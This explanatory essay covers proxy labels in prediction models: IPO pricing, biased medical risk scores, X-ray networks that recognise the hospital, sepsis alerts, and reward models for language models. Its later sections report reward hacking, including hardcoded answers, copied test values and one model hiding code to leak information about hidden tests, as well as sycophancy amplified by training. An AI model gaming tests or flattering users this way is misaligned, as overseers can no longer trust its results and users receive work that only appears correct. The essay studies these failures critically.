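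Another option is to train the network on a label other than a share price. *A neural network model to predict long-run operating performance of new ventures* (1998) used the later performance of the business. Investors' moods affect this label less, and it suits a long-term investor better than a first-day price does. However, it takes longer to obtain, and the money raised in the offering can change how the business performs. Cotter, Goyen and Hegarty, in *Offer pricing of Australian industrial IPOs*, compared offer prices with both market prices and accounting-based measures of value. An issuer could train a network on each kind of label and look closely at the companies for which the two differ.

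Labels based on market prices also exclude offerings that never reached the market. *Experimenting with Multi-modal Information to Predict Success of Indian IPOs* left out withdrawn offerings. *Analysis and forecasting of IPO underpricing* (2016), which used a neural network on data from Tehran, found that the probability of withdrawal was important for judging underpricing precisely. If issuers tend to withdraw when demand is weak, a network trained only on completed offerings will overrate companies that resemble the withdrawn ones.

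### What happens if issuers use the network's price

The first-day price partly depends on the offer price. One reason is that underwriters sometimes buy shares after the listing to prevent a fall. Another is that a low offer price may attract attention and extra buyers. Reber and Vencappa (2016), in *Deliberate premarket underpricing and aftermarket mispricing*, separate the first-day return into a discount that the issuer accepts on purpose and an error that the market makes afterwards. They find that more reputable underwriters are likely to support the price in early trading.

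Suppose that this effect is simple, and that every dollar added to the offer price takes 50 cents off the closing price:

closing price = 36 − 0.5 × offer price.

As in the original example, shares offered at $20 close at $26. If the issuer follows the network's recommendation and charges $26, they close at $23, and the buyers lose 12 per cent on the first day. A network retrained on such cases would recommend $23, at which the shares would close at $24.50. Further rounds would bring the recommendation closer to $24, the only price at which offer and close agree. If each extra dollar on the offer price lowered the close by more than a dollar, the recommendations would instead swing further from the price at which the two agree with each round.

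The network's first prediction of $26 was correct for an offer at $20. By acting on it, the issuer changed the relationship between the company's characteristics and its closing price. Fishing quotas based on catch estimates cause the same kind of relationship shift.

Removing underpricing could also drive buyers away. The economist Kevin Rock argued in 1986 that uninformed investors need a discount on average because they receive too many of the overpriced shares. In the Singapore data, investors applied for about 80 times the available shares in the average underpriced offering and about 11 times in the average overpriced one. Suppose an investor applies for $10,000 of shares in each of the 65 underpriced and 35 overpriced offerings, and shares are allotted in proportion to applications. At those levels of demand, she gets about $125 of each underpriced offering and about $910 of each overpriced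 one. If the underpriced shares rise by 30 per cent and the overpriced ones fall by 10 per cent, the average offering gains 16 per cent, but she loses about $750 on the $40,000 she invests.

If issuers used a network to eliminate the average gain, such an investor would lose even more and might stop applying. Demand would then fall below the level in the training data, and some offerings might fail. Economists dispute Rock's theory, partly because it is hard to tell informed investors from uninformed ones. Reber and Fong also review rival explanations, including the idea that strong companies underprice to signal their quality and recover the cost when they sell more shares later. Under that explanation too, pricing every offering at its predicted close would remove the underpricing that investors had been responding to.

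Rationing also limits how much investors can gain from such a model. Colak and colleagues estimate that their model would have identified about $300 billion of first-day gains between 2000 and 2016 and avoided more than $22 billion of losses. A single investor could have collected only a small part of those gains, because the most attractive offerings are usually the hardest to buy. If many investors followed the same model, each would receive fewer of the shares it picked. A test on past offerings cannot measure this effect, because the model had no influence on the demand it was predicting.

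An issuer could estimate the effect of its own price if it knew how closing prices respond when the offer price changes for reasons unrelated to demand. Past offerings rarely provide this, because issuers tend to charge more when they expect strong demand. A company also lists only once, so the comparison must be between similar companies. An underwriter with many clients could randomly set some offer prices slightly above its usual level and others slightly below, then compare how the two groups trade.

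## What have proxy labels and proxy inputs done in medicine?

Medical researchers can often check a proxy against later diagnoses and test results, which show how ill a patient was. The best-documented cases involve health spending used as a label for medical need, hospital markings in X-rays, and the tests and treatments that doctors order. Some of the models are neural networks and others are simpler statistical models, but both kinds can learn a proxy from the same data.

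### Medical spending as a label for need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so commercial algorithms help to decide who gets one. Health systems apply such algorithms to roughly 200 million people a year, by the industry's estimate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them. The algorithm was meant to measure each patient's need for care, but its label was the cost of that care, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims. There is no indication that it was a neural network.

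The researchers collected the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. If the score measures need equally well in both groups, patients with the same score should be equally ill on average:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

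where R is the score and H is a measure of health. One of the measures was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

Comparing average costs alone would have hidden this bias against Black patients, who cost more than white patients in the sample, $8,442 a year against $7,540. That was 12 per cent more, but they had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions. They also had fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black and white patients with equal spending did not have equal need, because more of the Black patients' spending went on interventions such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes. Obermeyer and colleagues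 attribute the gap between spending and need to unequal access to care.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM, a US health-policy foundation, they replaced patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of patients receiving extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

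The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure. According to NIHCM, the researchers judged alternative labels by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. The reduction is good evidence that the cost label caused most of the bias. But the new label was likely to do well on this test because both used the number of chronic conditions.

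A count of diagnoses is also a proxy for health, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded conditions. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Laboratory results and vital signs, a partial check, also showed more uncontrolled illness among Black patients with the same score. Even a perfect prediction of need would be only a proxy for benefit, because the patients with the greatest need may not benefit most from the programme.

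A model's inputs can also reflect how much health care people use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are not relevant to stroke but identify people who use a lot of health care. Such a model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

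In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional neural network with about seven million weights to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana.

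Two things probably contributed to this difference. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. And the program that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

The table gives the c-statistic for each combination of training and test hospitals, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the test images were new to the network.

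| Training hospitals | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. In roughly three quarters of the pairs that the c-statistic compares in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH, so a network can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

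A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai and for 95.6 per cent of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of an NIH image's 49 regions were each enough to identify its source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

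Training on one hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network could tell perfectly whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (32.8 per cent) than on the wards (41.1 per cent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

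These results show that a network can recognise a hospital, but they don't show that a pneumonia detector does so. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | c-statistic on both hospitals | c-statistic in Indiana |
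|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves, so this is strong evidence that the difference in rates between hospitals caused the inflated scores. The evidence that it worsened performance at other hospitals is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the network's highest and lowest scores there overlap.

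In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals also did better in Indiana than either network trained on one, though again the intervals overlap. Its use of the hospital as a proxy may therefore have done little damage there. The danger was that a buyer who saw its score of 0.931 would expect the same in Indiana, where it scored 0.815.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several research teams trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays without COVID-19 from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with the same type of network that Zech and colleagues used. They combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with more than 112,000 images from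 NIH.

The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original ones also produced a large drop, although the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region and research team. Simpler models, including logistic regression, had the same problem. The researchers also checked whether the Spanish test was harder because some infected patients had no visible signs of disease. The drop remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

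They then swapped the left-right markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of those swaps had a larger effect on the estimate for the uninfected patient, and none did for the infected patient. This shows that the network relied on the markers, but one pair of images is too few to tell how large the effect usually is.

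In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues also found that COVID-19 detectors were accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but inaccurate on those from other sources. They suggest that the networks used differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning.

Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, even in images from new hospitals. If most COVID-19 patients at both hospitals are men, a detector can use sex and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their detector's performance came from signs of the disease. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts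 that also worked in Spain.

Careful curation can remove some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, the project that supplied the Spanish COVID-19 images to DeGrave and colleagues. Their network still learned shortcuts when they combined those images with images of uninfected patients from another collection. A collection without obvious shortcuts can therefore be part of a larger dataset that has them, and checking for differences in sharpness and contrast will not find the markers.

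### Clinicians' actions as inputs

Medical records contain decisions as well as measurements. A doctor may order a blood test because a patient looks grey or seems confused, and that observation may never appear in the record as a number. The order is then a proxy input for the doctor's suspicion, and it is informative because doctors are often right.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For most of the tests they compared, the hour, day of the week and frequency of the orders predicted three-year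 survival more accurately than the results did. Neither study trained a neural network, but a network given the same records could learn the same patterns.

A model that relies on doctors' test orders can score well and still be useless as an early warning. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, for 40 of these 50 and for 110 of the other 950. A model that gives an alert whenever a doctor orders a culture detects 80 per cent of the cases and has a c-statistic of 0.84. But its alerts tell doctors nothing new, because they already suspect an infection in those 40 patients, and the model misses the same ten that they missed. Among patients without an order, every score is the same, so the c-statistic is 0.5, no better than chance.

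The same model could help a manager estimate how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow, since she has not seen the patients. But if doctors started waiting for an alert before ordering cultures, the model would lose the input it depends on.

### Sepsis alerts before and after treatment begins

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical-records software, sells a sepsis model that scores each hospital patient every 20 minutes. The model is a penalised logistic regression, not a neural network, and its inputs include antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of those stays (4.9 per cent).

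The researchers took the highest score in each stay before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps show how severe an infection is. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues had proposed a similar evaluation in 2021 to test whether a model adds to what clinicians know or repeats it.

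| Predictions counted | c-statistic | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

With the earliest cut-off, a patient with an alert was no more likely to develop sepsis than the average patient. This cut-off matters because in 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The c-statistic fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers stopped counting at the blood culture, and hardly at all, to 0.61, when they stopped at fluids.

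Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, but it differs from the leakage in the share-price studies. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, a score calculated at 12:20 can legitimately use that order, and an auditor who checks only when each input became available would approve it. But the person who receives the alert has already acted on the suspicion behind it.

Accuracy fell partly because less information is available early in a stay. The median number of clinical orders on record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a baseline model, also a logistic regression, that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data but no orders. Its c-statistic fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, about three fifths of the fall would have happened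 without any reliance on orders.

The scoring method could also have lowered both results. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas a patient without sepsis might have had several days to reach a high score. This might explain a c-statistic below 0.5, but it doesn't show that the model was useful as an early warning, since the baseline did slightly better without using any orders.

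Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release reported by Becker's Hospital Review that some of the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". An Epic spokesperson told the publication that several organisations had studied the model in their own clinical workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. Both could be right, because an alert might speed up care for a patient whom one doctor already suspects of having sepsis. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics with Epic's model.

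Other sepsis systems may do better. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a two-year study that followed patients in five hospitals while a system called TREWS was in use. Adams and colleagues, who ran the study, reported better outcomes when clinicians confirmed an alert quickly. Hospitals did not assign quick responses at random, so part of the benefit may come from better care in general. The same article mentions a sepsis algorithm that became much less accurate when the pandemic changed the mix of patients.

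Many sepsis models also train on a proxy label, the time at which a patient meets a formal definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model could therefore predict the label three hours in advance and still alert four hours after a typical clinician would have started treatment.

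### More recent models

The problem continued after the early COVID-19 detectors. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its c-statistic fell from 0.76 on the first set to 0.67 on the second, which covered a period ending almost a year later. Shortcuts could explain this drop, but so could changes in the patients or the disease. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* noted that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular types of network, and that adding data does not necessarily help. It presented tools for finding problems in an image collection before training.

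Newer networks for medical records have the same problem with clinicians' decisions. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, from 2026, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict complications from a patient's series of blood tests. Routine panels rarely include all 39 substances it uses, so another transformer fills in the missing values. The researchers point out that doctors often order tests because they suspect something, and that the prediction model still receives some information about which tests were ordered after the missing values are filled in. They ran control analyses to measure how much this information contributes.

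Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network, trained on a broad collection of data, that they can adapt to many tasks. The older X-ray studies give one reason for caution. Both Zech's and DeGrave's teams started from networks already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. DeGrave and colleagues expected this to discourage reliance on details of particular X-ray collections, but their detectors still learned shortcuts. Those networks were small by today's standards and had not trained on medical images beforehand, so the result does not show how current medical foundation models would perform.

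Research on Epic's model has moved from its accuracy to its effects on care. A preprint from May 2026, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, evaluates these effects with a quasi-experimental design, which compares groups without assigning them at random. Such a study can detect a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure, but it has to rule out other changes in care made at the same time as the cause.

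### When is a proxy legitimate?

Doctors also use proxies, such as a high temperature for infection, and few people would object to a model that uses temperature in the same way. A proxy is therefore arguably acceptable if it is available whenever the model is used and its relationship with the target quantity is stable.

Hospital markings fail this test when a network is used at a new hospital. But they would be of little use even if the network were used only at NIH and Mount Sinai and the pneumonia rates never changed. The markings identify the hospital, which a radiologist at Mount Sinai already knows. She needs help identifying which of her own patients have pneumonia. On that task, the network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.805, almost the same as the network trained on data from Mount Sinai alone.

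Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the tubes appear in many of the X-rays that show one. Zech and colleagues note that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. This might work at every hospital, since doctors everywhere use the same treatment. But in an emergency department, the network could miss patients whose lungs have just collapsed and who have no tube yet, and these patients most need a diagnosis.

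Medical spending was available for every insured patient, and its relationship with illness may have been quite stable over time. But that relationship differed between Black and white patients, so its stability preserved the bias. An insurer can still use the same predictions to forecast its budget, because cost is then the quantity it wants to predict.

The argument therefore needs two more conditions. The proxy's errors must not differ between the groups the model compares, and the prediction must give its user information she does not already have. In a COVID-19 detector, a patient's sex could fail the second condition even if it predicted infection reliably everywhere, because a doctor who requests an X-ray reading wants to know what is visible in the lungs.

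A clinician's judgment can sometimes meet all four conditions. Belfer summarises a study of more than 2.3 million emergency visits by children, in which two models used data from the first four hours of care to predict sepsis within 48 hours. One was a logistic regression and the other combined many decision trees, so neither was a neural network. Their inputs included vital signs, age and the urgency level that staff assign when a child arrives. That level reflects a clinician's opinion, but it is available early and does not depend on a decision to treat sepsis. Doctors might still recognise some cases within those four hours, so the models should also be tested the way Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's, by counting only predictions made before anyone ordered treatment.

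## What happens when a language model is trained or scored on a proxy?

A language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, writes the answers that a grader scores, so training can teach it to produce whatever raises the score. The pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues trained, by contrast, could not change the markings on an X-ray.

Developers want a language model to give good answers, but no formula measures an answer's quality, and paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much. They therefore train another network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgments, and use its score as a proxy for quality. As the language model gets better at raising that score, the score can stop tracking quality.

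### How a reward model works

People called labellers read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and training adjusts its weights until the formula

P(labeller prefers answer 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, as the usual one. If two scores differ by 1, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73 per cent. If they differ by 2, it is 88 per cent.

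In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to adjusting the weights, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

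The labellers' choices are proxy labels, because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks better. Developers can test the reward model on held-out comparisons, but these usually contain answers written before the optimisation. A good result on them is weak evidence that the reward model will correctly judge the unusual answers that the language model later learns to write.

### Picking the best of 100 answers

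Best-of-n sampling is simple enough to analyse with the measurement-error model, P = T + e. Here T is an answer's quality and P is its score, and both T and e follow normal distributions. Let T have variance 1. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the expected score of the chosen answer is 2.51 × √(1 + var(e)). Its expected quality is smaller by the usual shrinkage factor of 1/(1 + var(e)), which gives

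expected T = 2.51/√(1 + var(e)).

With an error variance of 0.25, the chosen answer has an expected score of 2.80 and an expected quality of 2.24. With an error variance of 1, the expected score rises to 3.55 and the expected quality falls to 1.77. A developer who looked only at scores would therefore prefer the noisier reward model, even though the answer it selects is worse on average.

Both choices are still much better than a random answer, which has an expected quality of zero, and quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. With normal errors, a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same result and conclude that this kind of noise alone can never lower quality. The noise only makes quality rise less than the score does.

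### How more selection can make answers worse

Quality can fall if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a reward model is exact for 99 answers in 100, but a fault adds between ten and a thousand points to the remaining one, whatever its quality. If any candidate triggers the fault, the faulty answer with the largest error will win, and its expected quality is about zero. The table compares this reward model with the two that have normal errors.

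| Number of candidates | Expected quality, normal error with variance 0.25 | Expected quality, normal error with variance 1 | Expected quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 1.83 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With ten candidates, the faulty reward model is the best of the three. With 1,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly triggers the fault, and its selection is no better than a random choice. A developer who tested the reward model on a few dozen ordinary answers could easily miss the fault.

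Reinforcement learning can cause the same failure without a large pool of candidates. Best-of-n only selects from the answers a language model already writes, while reinforcement learning trains the model to write high-scoring answers more often. A high-scoring pattern that starts out in one answer in 100 can become the model's normal style.

The errors can also be systematic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer ones were always better. It may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, although extra length adds nothing beyond some point. They mention having seen optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

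### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure how far optimisation can go before quality drops, researchers need to know the quality of many answers. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgments by using a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, and treating its scores as the true quality. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

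The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score generally continued to climb. The researchers described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the optimised model's answers differ in probability from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling they found

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d in the formula.

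Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. It also shows that the gain from best-of-n disappears slowly as candidates are added. If the gain peaked at 100 candidates, a developer would need about five million to lose all of it. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can, because each step builds on the last.

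The gold model was right by definition in this experiment, which therefore left out any weakness in real labellers' judgments. Gao and colleagues also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate the scoring process, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

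### Answer length

Length is the best-known feature that reward models use in place of quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists several others related to format, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages. Developers did not choose any of these as proxies.

It is less clear how strongly length affects current reward models. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The answers the reward model chose were on average only 7.5 per cent longer than those it rejected, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. The reward model still picked the longest candidate for 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with the 20 per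 cent expected by chance, although some of those answers may have been the best.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also found a preference for length that made little difference to accuracy. On a test of moral judgment based on utilitarianism, each extra token (a word or part of a word) raised the log-odds that a reward model would prefer a candidate by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens would multiply the odds by about two to four. Yet the estimated accuracy for candidates of equal length was within 0.03 of the original figure.

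A small preference can still matter once a language model trains on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the human comparisons. The correlations in *PIKA* describe a fixed set of answers, so they cannot rule out such amplification.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses mathematics questions to separate length from correctness, because their correct answers can be short or long. For each question, the researchers prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model may score the padded version highly, but wordiness alone should never make it score a wrong answer above a correct one. This standard is more useful than complete indifference to length, because some questions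 need long answers.

### Agreement with the user

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user reveals in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that labellers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that optimising against a reward model trained on such choices sometimes made answers less truthful.

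As with the coached students' exam marks, the fault is in the labels, so a reward model that predicted labellers perfectly would reproduce it.

A short calculation shows how training can enlarge a modest preference. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant c times the divergence from the original model, to stop the model from changing too much. If answers either agree or disagree with a false belief and are otherwise equal, the best policy under this objective satisfies

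new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(g/c),

where g is the extra score for agreement. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a g of 0.5, and the original model agrees in 30 per cent of cases. With c at 0.25, the trained model agrees in 76 per cent of cases. With c at 0.1, it agrees in 98 per cent, although more than a third of the labellers' choices went the other way.

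In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. The episode shows that pre-release checks can miss a model's learned tendency to agree with users, but it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from labellers' preferences.

### Reward hacking in coding tasks

For programming, developers can replace the reward model with automatic tests that run the code and check its output. This removes the influence of the labellers' tastes, but passing the tests is still a proxy for correct code. A program with the expected answers written into it would pass without computing anything.

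Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting its gaps or accidental features instead of improving the intended outcome. The definition covers exploiting tests or a learned reward, tampering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting unmeasured aspects of quality.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied whether language models learn this habit in one setting and carry it to another. The researchers trained models in a simple controlled environment, then gave them more realistic programming problems with up to three visible tests each and the rest hidden. A monitor flagged a solution as a hack if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values to pass them. Hacking increased after training in every model, and reached a rate of 0.41 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with about 7 billion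 weights. This rate is not a share of all solutions, because by that measure a model too weak to pass any visible test would appear never to hack.

Rates in other tests are often much lower. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where models use software tools to complete tasks, the rates ranged from zero to 13.9 per cent.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
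| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate. *EvalSafetyGap* reports a rate of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had not had the same reinforcement learning. The comparison suggests that this training encouraged exploits, but it involves only one family of models. The Claude models' results are evidence that a model can score high without cheating.

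Task difficulty also seems to affect reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 20 coding tasks and observed attempts at reward hacking on 18 of them. More models tended to make such attempts on tasks where rewards varied most between runs, a sign that those tasks were at the limit of the models' ability. A benchmark of easy tasks could therefore make a model look more honest than it would be on hard ones.

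*Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. But deciding what counts as reward hacking is partly a matter of judgment. In one task, which asked for a repair to a faulty build system, the researchers' method flagged inspecting the system's configuration, but they decided this was ordinary engineering. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reduces the need for such judgments by planting loopholes in 89 coding environments, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. But the program detects only the use of planted loopholes, and a model might find others.

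### Benchmark scores as proxies for ability

A benchmark score is also a proxy when people use it to judge what a model can do. One widely cited measure is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model would complete in half of its attempts, where length means how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works. METR runs a model six times on each of more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for the probability of success against task length.

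In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs that involved cheating.

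| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A customer who wants honestly completed work might reasonably count cheating as failure, but this could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, because some of those runs would have failed without it.

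METR had to rely on other proxies, namely other benchmark results and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of the benchmark results and had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

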